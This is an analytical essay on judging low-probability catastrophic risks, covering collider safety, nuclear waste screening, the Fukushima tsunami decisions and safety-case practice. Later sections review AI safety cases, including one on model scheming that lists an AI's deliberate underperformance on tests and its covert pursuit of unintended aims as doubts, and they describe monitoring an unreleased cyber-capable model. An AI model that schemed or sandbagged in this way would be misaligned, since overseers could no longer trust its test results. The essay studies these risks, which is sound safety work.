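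Two arguments for the collider's safety were later found to have weaknesses. Later work in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why accelerators could not make black holes. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that the Earth's survival showed such collisions to be safe. If collisions did destroy planets, only people on the surviving planets could examine the evidence, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. After correcting for this, they still found a yearly risk below one in a trillion.

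The weakest part of the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. People often give a bad argument for a true conclusion. If someone finds a mistake in the proof that strangelets are harmless, it makes sense to fall back on the other evidence, which may be very reassuring. If the risk in the flawed case is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example falls to about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what number to use, so the formula cannot show that the collider was dangerous. It does show that a claimed risk of one in a billion needs support from outside the calculation that produced it.

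They also consider the objection that the formula would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two chances cancel. This works for pencils because nobody has described how a pencil could end the world, but it wouldn't work for the strangelet, because physicists had described how one could and leaving the collider off would avoid it.

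### The second collider

A further argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. CERN had that kind of support when it prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. By then most of the concern was about black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that any microscopic black hole would evaporate before it reached the detector's walls, by a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. They also pointed out that for billions of years cosmic rays had been striking the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars at energies above the LHC's. RHIC itself had provided evidence on strangelets, because its measurements fitted simple models in which strangelets were unlikely to form.

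Critics asked what would happen if Hawking's prediction was wrong. Steven Giddings and Mangano answered in a long paper that Ord and colleagues treat as three arguments in sequence. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes decay quickly. Second, if they don't decay, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays and would not have survived if they were dangerous. Third, if both arguments fail, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap it. Astronomers can see white dwarfs far too old for that to be happening.

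If each of the three arguments had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because all three arguments use the same background physics, but together the arguments are still much stronger than any one alone. They also give someone who doubts Hawking another reason to accept the conclusion. Ord and colleagues praised the paper but thought it did not settle the question. If people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the research, and the whole case for safety had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had argued for a figure that low.

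They suggest that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, and that the two should then criticise each other's work. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* also recommends two teams, but with the first arguing for safety. It explains that ordinary scientific habits are not enough here, because researchers often drop a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right in order to get work done, whereas even a one in a million chance of error is too large to dismiss when the planet is at stake.

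The chair of the release review can apply the formula to more ordinary stakes. Suppose the engineers calculate that the sensor fault has a probability of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the probability of the fault is 20%. The total is about 0.2%, twice the break-even probability. Refining the calculation to one in a billion would leave the total at about 0.2%. If a second team confirmed the result by a different method, with its own 1% chance of a mistake, the total would fall to about 0.002%.

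### Yucca Mountain and the written cut-off

Anyone who buries nuclear waste has to consider many more scenarios than the three the collider reviewers had to answer, over a period in which ice ages may come and go. The US Department of Energy planned to put spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency set the safety standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would decide whether to license the repository. The department had to use a calculation called a performance assessment to show that the repository would meet the standards.

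The department had to review the *features, events and processes* that might affect the repository, whether or not anyone had raised them as concerns. A feature might be a fracture in the rock, an event an earthquake, and a process the slow corrosion of a container. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also includes interactions between the natural and artificial barriers. The department could then leave an item out of the calculation on any of three grounds.

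The first is probability. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) says that the assessments "shall not include" anything with less than one chance in 100 million a year of occurring. An earlier wording, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limits on performance assessments*, set the cut-off at one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. The two cut-offs are nearly the same, because one chance in 100 million a year adds up to almost exactly one in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

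The second ground is consequence. The department need not work out the effects of a more likely event if leaving the event out would not significantly change the results. The chair of the release review could ignore next week's power cut for much the same reason.

The third is that the regulations have already settled the matter. For example, they require the department to assume, when it calculates contamination in a slice of the groundwater plume, that the slice is at right angles to the main direction of flow, so it doesn't have to consider other angles. They also define a class of "unlikely" events, with a chance of between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million a year. The department must leave these out when it checks the groundwater standard or considers people drilling into the repository by accident, but not when it checks the main limit on people's exposure to radiation.

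This comes close to what Kent wanted for colliders, since the government fixed the limits in advance and in public. A fixed cut-off also makes more sense here than it did for Buffon, who applied his to every kind of decision. A repository holds a known amount of waste, so the possible harm has an upper limit, and a regulator can choose a cut-off probability to suit that limit. Because the wording is "shall not", nobody can require the department to account for an event below the cut-off, and the department can't include a remote but helpful event to improve its results.

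However, the effect of the cut-off depends heavily on the period considered. Regulators later required the department to look beyond 10,000 years, to a million. An event with a chance of just under one in 100 million a year has a chance of nearly 1% over a million years, but the calculation still excludes it. Under the rule, as published by FindLaw, the department must carry the events it has already included into the later period. It must also assess earthquakes and volcanic activity in that period, subject to the same yearly cut-off.

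Whether an event falls below the cut-off also depends on how broadly people define it, which is the grouping problem again. Suppose that volcanic activity has a chance of 3 in 100 million a year of breaking into the repository. That is above the cut-off, so the department has to include it. If someone split it into ten entries, one for each part of the repository that the magma might reach first, each would have a chance of 3 in a billion and would fall below the cut-off. To prevent this, the screeners have to compare the probability of the whole event with the cut-off before anyone divides it up. A written list lets a reviewer check for such splitting by looking for neighbouring entries in which the same waste escapes in the same way and adding their probabilities together.

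Ord and colleagues' objection also applies to an estimated probability this small. Suppose a geologist puts an event at one in a billion a year, a tenth of the cut-off. If there is a 1% chance that the geological model is badly wrong, and the true figure would then be one in 100,000, the total is about one in 10 million, ten times the cut-off. Nearly all of that total comes from the chance that the model is wrong, which a screener omits by writing down only "one in a billion, therefore excluded".

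Aviation regulators use an even smaller number, about one in a billion per flight hour, as the target designers must meet for any failure that would bring down an airliner. The government abandoned the Yucca Mountain project before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided on a licence, so nobody's safety ever depended on the screening.

### Fukushima Daiichi and the tsunami estimate

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stands on Japan's Pacific coast. Its first four reactor buildings were on ground 10 metres above the local reference sea level. A tsunami higher than that could flood the electrical equipment that kept the reactors cool.

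In July 2002, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment of earthquakes off eastern Japan, where one in 1896 had caused a huge tsunami. It concluded that a similar earthquake could happen anywhere in a long zone beside the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, and put the chance of one somewhere in the zone at about 20% within 30 years. Five months earlier, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published its own method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants, in which it assumed no such earthquake in the trench off Fukushima.

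The new assessment was based on only three earthquakes of this type in about 400 years, and experts disagreed about where the first, in 1611, had started. According to a Tokyo High Court judgment on the Courts of Japan website, the Cabinet Office's disaster-prevention staff objected before the assessment was published. They noted that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima and doubted that the assessment could justify heavy spending on defences. They would have preferred to stop it, but settled for a warning in the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its own work on a scale from A to D, giving an A for the size of the possible earthquake but a C ("somewhat low") for both the area and the probability.

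The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to recheck its defences after the government tightened earthquake guidelines in 2006. A TEPCO subsidiary used the engineering society's method to model an earthquake like the one in 1896, but in the sea off Fukushima, as the assessment allowed. In spring 2008 it reported that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site. Until then, TEPCO had designed for about 5.5 metres.

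On 10 June 2008, the company's tsunami specialists presented this figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of its nuclear division. It surprised everyone from outside the team. The specialists explained that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 metres high on top of the existing ground, or a lower wall with an offshore breakwater. One of them said that the official assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that there was no scientific way to refute it and the government's reviewers would expect TEPCO to take it into account. Muto asked how reliable the calculations were and told the team to find out which permits a breakwater would need.

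In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, learned in August that TEPCO would build whatever defences the society's study showed were needed. The plant kept running, and TEPCO did not give the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator until 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant's 10-metre-high ground. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, the fuel in three reactors overheated, and hydrogen explosions wrecked two reactor buildings within three days.

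### What the courts decided in 2025

Lawyers designated to act as prosecutors charged Muto, Takekuro and TEPCO's former chairman with negligence over injuries and 44 deaths, mostly of people who had to endure long evacuations. The former chairman died before the case ended. On 5 March 2025, the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittal of the other two.

The judges asked whether the two men had information that would make them recognise a *realistic* possibility of a tsunami above 10 metres. The lower courts had found that they did not, and the judges saw no good reason to disturb that finding. The 2002 assessment lacked positive support that experts generally accepted, its own publisher rated its reliability low, and neither nuclear regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it. Since this was a criminal case, the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the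 men had such information.

The precaution the executives were supposed to have taken also mattered. The prosecution had not shown that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall or other works by March 2011, so the only remaining precaution was shutting the plant down. The lower court had held that a company needs a correspondingly firm warning before it must take so drastic a step, especially if it has a legal duty to supply electricity. Masahide Maeda (2025), in the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, defends the final appeal decision as the result one would expect from Japan's earlier negligence cases.

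Shareholders had meanwhile sued former directors for the money the accident cost the company. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO about 13.3 trillion yen (some $90 billion). According to The Asahi Shimbun's *'Angry' court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs' inaction* (2022), the court found that the assessment had "considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. It held that a company running nuclear plants must prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025, finding that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

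The High Court's test was broader than the question in the criminal case. The court weighed how severe an accident would be against how important the electricity was, given what people knew at the time, and required a possibility foreseeable enough to create a duty to act. TEPCO's two plants in Fukushima produced electricity equal to about 23% of its region's yearly demand. The judges considered the stakes, but held that high stakes alone could not turn a weak warning into a legal duty.

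The best case for the executives is that two expert bodies disagreed, and the executives asked one of them to look again. The 15.7-metre figure combined an earthquake from one body with a method from the other, although the second body had deliberately not assumed an earthquake in that area. A company also cannot build a sea wall for every scenario that science cannot refute.

On the other side, the warning came from the government's own specialists, and TEPCO's specialists thought the company could not ignore it. In a 2004 survey of experts by the engineering society's committee, the seismologists gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such earthquakes could happen anywhere in the zone, and 0.4 to the view that they could not happen off Fukushima. Two other nuclear operators were already basing their plans on the assessment. Critics of the rulings sometimes claim more than this.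 The High Court examined whether TEPCO's executive committee had already approved measures that the defendants then rejected, as the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center says in CNIC's *News Watch*, and found that the committee had made no decision about tsunamis.

The courts declined to punish the executives or make them pay trillions of yen, but neither ruling means that they decided well. In a separate opinion in the criminal case, Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittal but thought that TEPCO had a duty to report the estimate promptly and had neglected it for more than two years and ten months. If TEPCO had reported it, the government could have ordered the company to protect the plant. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not have restarted until the work was complete, so the reactors might well have been off when the tsunami came. Kusano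 admitted that nobody can be sure the government would have given the order. The court could not decide the case on this basis because the prosecution had not charged the executives with failing to report.

### Judging the decision without the tsunami

Anyone judging the June 2008 decision fairly has to ask what would have been reasonable if no tsunami had come. Readers today know that one did, so it is hard not to see the 15.7-metre figure as a prediction that came true, but the executives saw one of many alarming calculations. The real tsunami also differed from the estimate, and the magnitude 9.0 earthquake was far larger than the one in the assessment. In a case about the state's liability, described in Jiji Press's *Tokyo High Court Denies State Responsibility over N-Disaster* (2021), the judges concluded that the real tsunami differed so much from the estimate that neither a sea wall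 nor waterproofing would have prevented the accident. The District Court in the shareholders' case later thought that precautions very probably would have worked.

TEPCO had some numbers of its own. A study it received in 2004 put the chance of a tsunami reaching 10 metres at one of the reactors at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. Taking the District Court's 13.3 trillion yen as the loss, that is an average of about 133 million yen a year, roughly $900,000. Nobody would shut down a large power station to avoid an average loss of that size. (The damages figure comes from hindsight too, and it leaves out harm that money cannot repair, but the directors could have foreseen an enormous loss.)

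The method behind the 1 in 100,000 estimate was still experimental, though, so the flawed-argument formula applies. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the study was badly wrong, and that the true risk would then be 1 in 1,000 a year. The total risk is about 1 in 9,000 a year, and the average loss rises to around 1.5 billion yen. This might still not justify a shutdown, but it would easily justify cheaper precautions. In February 2008, TEPCO staff had listed spare motors for the seawater pumps and better seals on building doors, although they had a smaller tsunami in mind. Sending the estimate to the regulator would have cost almost nothing.

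Asking the engineering society was therefore a reasonable way to find out more, but until it answered, TEPCO's defences were the same as if the chance of a 15.7-metre tsunami had been zero. A decision-maker who asks for a possibility to be studied still has to decide what to do in the meantime. They could at least set a date for the answer, take the cheap precautions at once and tell whoever can order the expensive ones.

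## How a safety case handles a doubt once it is raised

Engineers who write a *safety case* work under a stricter rule than TEPCO's executives did. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the strictest versions, once someone records a doubt about the argument, nobody may claim the system is safe until the doubt is answered or someone with the authority to accept it does so. Under this rule, TEPCO could still have asked for a study of the tsunami estimate, but it could not have claimed in the meantime that its defences were adequate.

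According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed, often after disasters such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Regulators set the goals and left companies to show how they would meet them, because detailed rules tend to lag behind fast-changing technology. Some AI developers have now taken up the idea.

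### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the company in the release example *claims* that its controller always stops the machine when it should. Its *evidence* is a log of a thousand clean restarts. The company also needs an *argument* for why the log supports the claim, and this argument depends on the assumption that the test restarts were like those in customers' factories. Writing the assumption down gives reviewers something specific to question.

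A *defeater* is a recorded doubt that, if correct, would break a step in the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds by what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater, such as a report of a machine that kept running, attacks the claim. An *undermining* defeater, such as a suspicion that the test equipment was faulty, attacks the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim.

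The engineer's question about the sensors is an undercutting defeater. She accepts the log but points out that restarts with healthy sensors reveal little about restarts with broken ones. The company has to fill this gap in its case even if the fault turns out not to exist.

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that treats a claim with an open defeater as *unsupported*, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. If people investigate the doubt and can't settle it, the claim stays unsupported. A recorded defeater stays open even if people stop talking about it, unlike the subject of the butler, which Lewis's dinner guests could drop and soon forget.

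### Four ways to close a doubt

The company can answer the doubt with evidence, for example by breaking a sensor on purpose and restarting the controller many times. If the controller always stops the machine, the defeater fails and the claim regains its support.

If the test exposes a real fault, the company can change the system so that the machine stops whenever the sensors disagree. This change may create new hazards, so it should start a new search for doubts. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of adding a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, which means the engineers have to consider what happens if the suppression system fails.

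The company can also narrow the claim. If the sensors disagree only in the cold, it could claim that the controller is safe in factories kept above 10°C. That is an honest answer only if the company stops selling the controller to colder factories, because improving the document does not reduce the danger there.

Finally, somebody can accept the defeater as a *residual doubt*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in established safety practice, a *risk owner* decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it. Under a British principle, the owner should make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" and may stop when further effort would be *grossly* disproportionate to the improvement. This is more cautious than the expected-value test. A precaution that costs 0.1 and saves 0.05 on average fails the expected-value test, but the owner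 might still have to pay for it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

### Counting doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed *eliminative argumentation*, a method based on the idea that confidence in a claim should grow as engineers remove reasons to doubt it. Engineers list these reasons and try to eliminate them one by one. If they eliminate eight out of ten, their confidence is "8 out of 10", which is a count, not a probability of 80%.

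The score counts every doubt equally, but some doubts matter much more than others. Suppose nine faults each have a probability of 0.01% and a tenth has a probability of 1%. Eliminating the nine small ones gives a score of 9 out of 10 but lowers the total probability only from 1.09% to 1%. Eliminating just the large one gives a score of 1 out of 10 but lowers the total to 0.09%, which is below the break-even point in the release example. A team can also lower its score by looking harder and finding more doubts. The list is still valuable because people have to write down what would remove each doubt, but the score is a poor guide to whether to release.

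Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or merely restore it. That seems to depend on whether people had already allowed for the doubt. If they had, a good answer should raise their confidence. If they hadn't, the doubt should first have lowered it, as the question about banknotes should have lowered John's, and the answer may only restore it.

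### What counts as a credible doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, put less weight on counting. Engineers using their method build a logically sound case, search for defeaters, and then assess any residual doubts. They aim for what Bloomfield and Rushby call *indefeasible* assurance. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, this means being confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". New information might still emerge, but nobody should be able to point to credible information that would overturn the conclusion.

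The word "credible" presumably excludes deceiving demons, but it is less clear what else it excludes. If it means "above some fixed probability", it has the same problems as Buffon's threshold. If it means "probable enough to change the decision", it adds nothing to the rest of the phrase. The second reading is better, but the engineers then need at least a rough upper limit on the probability of each doubt they dismiss, and some idea of the stakes.

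Someone also has to decide which doubts are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an evaluator sign a statement explaining why the case is sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong. This at least makes one person answerable for the judgment. In a company, the people who decide may be the ones who built the system, whereas in a trial neither the prosecutor nor the defence lawyer decides which doubts are reasonable. Barrett and colleagues warn that people judging their own system will tend to reason towards the conclusion that it is safe. They recommend appointing challengers inside and outside the company to find flaws. They expect the two sides' biases largely to cancel out, though this seems unlikely if the developer controls what the challengers can see.

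Aviation accidents show why this judgment matters. Bloomfield and Rushby trace failures in modern aircraft to safety requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards. They say that no accident in a modern aircraft has resulted from engineers failing to check that it met its requirements. In the Boeing 737 crashes they cite, the developers of software called MCAS had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

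### Putting numbers on a cyber argument

Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on an *inability argument*, which relies on an AI model being incapable of serious harm. The claim was that releasing the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk. They started from another team's template and worked out one fragment in detail, with invented figures. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that are not yet understood, so the fragment claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline: one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The two defeaters are that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks and that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure.

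The fragment depends on seven judgments about its evidence and assumptions, each held with between 60% and 90% confidence. If the judgments are independent, multiplying these confidences gives about 17% for the whole fragment. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts here total 150%, so this method gives a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgment. If the company in the release example had a seven-step argument and wanted a total doubt of 0.1%, it could allow a doubt of only about 1 in 7,000 at each step.

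These figures measure confidence in the argument. They don't give the chance of a disaster, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as with the collider. At 17% confidence, the argument gives the decision-maker little reassurance, so the decision depends on what other evidence there is.

To estimate the probability that a defeater is correct, Barrett and colleagues adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often events happened than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. The panel then gave seven of the eight defeaters in the original template probabilities between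 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round its fine-tuning.

Repeating the exercise ten times gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. But an estimate can be repeatable and still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts.

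They also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that could require the largest changes. The team then scores the rest by adding the probability that the defeater is correct to the amount by which refuting it would raise confidence in the main claim, and dividing by the effort needed to investigate it:

| Defeater | Probability | Gain in confidence if refuted | Effort | Score |
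|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team should therefore start with detection. But because the formula adds the probability to the gain, a doubt that makes no difference to the main claim can rank first. With a probability of 0.9, a gain of zero and an effort of 0.6, it would score 1.5. Barrett and colleagues notice that the probabilities far outweigh the gains, and advise teams to check how much the result depends on the weight they give each factor. Multiplying the probability by the gain would be a simpler fix, since a doubt that changes nothing would then score zero.

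Their conclusion about numerical confidence is largely negative. Many of the inputs are subjective judgments about a future that may not resemble the past. A more thorough case can also receive a lower figure, because every extra claim adds some doubt, so a team could raise its figure by leaving out steps. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one a positive view. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they think the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument but shouldn't be trusted as absolute measures of confidence.

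### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In the first branch of the case, the company argues that a model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. In the second, it uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

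Barrett joined a different team to examine DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes about four person-months of work with little input from DeepMind. Bloomfield co-wrote the paper, so the review is not an independent test of Assurance 2.0. The review lists twenty defeaters, including ten that DeepMind had already named. The table gives the main ones.

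| Part of the case | Doubts DeepMind had named | Doubts the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| The main claim | None | It covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming |
| What a model needs to do severe harm | It might act too fast for people to stop it, and people might watch it less closely than they watch employees | Its surroundings might supply the information or access it lacks, and nobody has shown that the oversight works |
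| What the tests show | They may be too hard or too specific, and the model may have underperformed on purpose | They mainly test the model without the tools and memory it would have in use, and the pass mark is arbitrary |

The totals of ten and ten are a poor guide to which doubts matter. One entry repeats another for a different group of tests, whereas the mismatch between the main claim and the argument affects the whole case. The reviewers recommend either narrowing that claim or adding arguments to cover the other kinds of harm. Similarly, they think the tests moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably show certain behaviours during testing, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

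The reviewers also look for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the premise as written. The Knight Capital case is weaker, because the loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but because they were accidents, they don't show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose without being caught.

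DeepMind described the defeaters it had identified as important but expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers inferred that DeepMind had accepted these defeaters as residual doubts, and objected that it neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. That criticism is fair if DeepMind relied on the case to decide how to use the model, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it had or whether the case was only a research exercise. If it was only research, publishing a list of open problems was reasonable.

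The reviewers also ask for a statement of what would make the case expire. This matters more for an AI model than for most machines, because the case relies on the model lacking some abilities that the developer is trying to improve. Planning and awareness of its situation, for example, make a model more useful but also better able to scheme.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, reduce the risks and keep a *hazard log* that tracks what remains to be done. AI safety cases tend to focus on release and on whether tests have found dangerous abilities. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where safety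 comes from engineering decisions throughout development and not merely from passing tests.

How a doubt is handled depends partly on when it is raised. An engineer who questions the sensors during design may prompt only a change to a drawing. If her first chance to question them is at the release review, the same change may delay a finished product, which gives her colleagues a strong motive to judge her doubt not credible. A hazard log lets the people at the final review see doubts that others raised years earlier.

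Feakins and colleagues also find a gap in the logic. In the original cyber template, a claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and Fox's team expanded this claim in their study. Without an argument, a reviewer has no stated assumption to question, and so can easily miss an undercutting doubt like the engineer's.

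A company can follow every step of the established practice and still produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this danger. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows that safety cases work as a way of regulating. The objection that AI developers depart from established practice is therefore insufficient by itself. The stronger criticism is that, without a hazard log or a risk owner, a doubt can be lost without anyone having decided to set it aside.

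### The sensor fault from start to finish

At the release review, the engineer's doubt is logged as a defeater against the claim that the controller always stops the machine when it should. The claim is now unsupported, so the chair can't approve Monday's release based on the safety case. The engineers break a sensor on a spare controller and restart the controller several hundred times. The tests confirm the doubt, because in the cold the healthy sensor starts late and the controller sometimes acts on the broken one.

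The engineers change the software so that the machine can't start until both sensors agree. Someone then points out that impatient operators might disconnect a sensor to start the machine, which becomes a new defeater. The engineers answer it by programming the controller not to run with a sensor missing. One version of the original doubt remains, because both sensors might give the same wrong reading and the software would not catch it. The engineers put the probability of this at no more than 0.02%, an average loss of about 0.2 units. A third sensor of a different type would cost 5 units, 25 times the benefit, so the head of engineering accepts the residual doubt and records what would reopen the question.

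The procedure could have failed at the first step if somebody had worded the doubt badly:

| Wording in the log | What would seem to answer it |
|---|---|
| The controller may not cope with sensor failure | Any test in which a sensor failed and the machine stopped |
| A sensor may fail while the machine is running | Existing tests of failures during operation |
| If the sensors disagree just after a restart, the controller may act on the broken one | Restarts with a deliberately broken sensor, in warm and cold conditions |

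The first two wordings would have let the company close the defeater with tests it had already run, and the fault would have reached customers. The person who raised a doubt should therefore approve its wording and agree in advance what result would answer it. Someone other than the product's manager should decide whether the result answers the doubt.

The last step can fail too, because residual doubts add up just as the forty small risks did. Suppose the hardware, software and testing teams each accept two residual doubts, each with a probability of 0.02%, and record them in separate sections of the safety case. If the six faults are separate, their combined probability is about 0.12%, which is above the break-even point even though no risk owner has approved a bad bet.

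One person should therefore own the total, with the authority to reopen doubts that others have accepted. That person also needs to look for weaknesses that the doubts share. For Bloomfield and Rushby, residual doubts include small concerns that affect many pieces of evidence at once. If all six estimates came from the same faulty test rig, they could all be too low, and the total would then be too low even if they were added correctly.

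## Failure scenarios raised before an AI model is released

Companies that build the most capable AI models conduct their own release reviews and publish part of their reasoning in reports called *system cards*. Many of the scenarios they consider are disasters that no AI model has yet caused, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon. The reviewers therefore have no accident record to consult for these, and the model may behave differently when people test it than when they use it.

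### Acting on a danger that nobody can exclude

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 the company was about to release ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could give a novice this kind of help, but would treat it as High anyway.

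According to Fortune (2025), this meant that the agent would refuse requests that might be intended to help make a bioweapon, and that experts would review suspicious ones. An OpenAI employee said that releasing the agent without such precautions would have been "deeply irresponsible", although nobody could say for sure that it was dangerous. OpenAI gave the same reason, in almost the same words, for treating GPT-5 as High. Marisa Coulton reported for Bloomberg (2025) that by December the company was assuming its new models could pose a High risk.

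The worried engineers at NASA had to prove that *Columbia* was in danger. Under OpenAI's rule, someone who wants to do without the safeguards has to show that the danger is absent. The rule makes sense because safeguards usually cost much less than cancelling a release. Suppose that in the release example a safeguard costs 0.2 units and would prevent nine failures out of ten:

| Probability that the scenario is real | Release without the safeguard | Release with it | Wait |
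|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −4.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2% | −19.0 | −1.2 | 0 |

The safeguard is worth adding once the probability exceeds about 0.02%, which is far too low for anyone to call the scenario likely. But above about 0.8%, the company should wait even if it has the safeguard. If a reviewer can say only "we can't rule it out", the probability could fall in either of the last two rows. The rule gives a good reason to add safeguards, but the company still needs some estimate of the danger to decide whether they are enough.

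A harder case for the rule arose in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

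OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so the testers built another set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, and in separate tests it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Twenty-five days after tightening its controls, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It released Astra two days later with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening its controls, it would have spent those 25 days working on a Critical model under weaker ones.

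The precautions delayed training and took up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. These steps were partly a response to an attack in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some of the burden falls on the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on Astra also stop some agencies and businesses from using it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

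The 2025 framework said that if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when the company could not rule out that a model had reached Critical, it stopped the work that did not meet its new rules but continued training on a smaller scale. That may have been a reasonable response to an unconfirmed danger, but it shows that "treating a danger as present" can mean taking only some of the prescribed precautions.

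### Which dangers get this treatment

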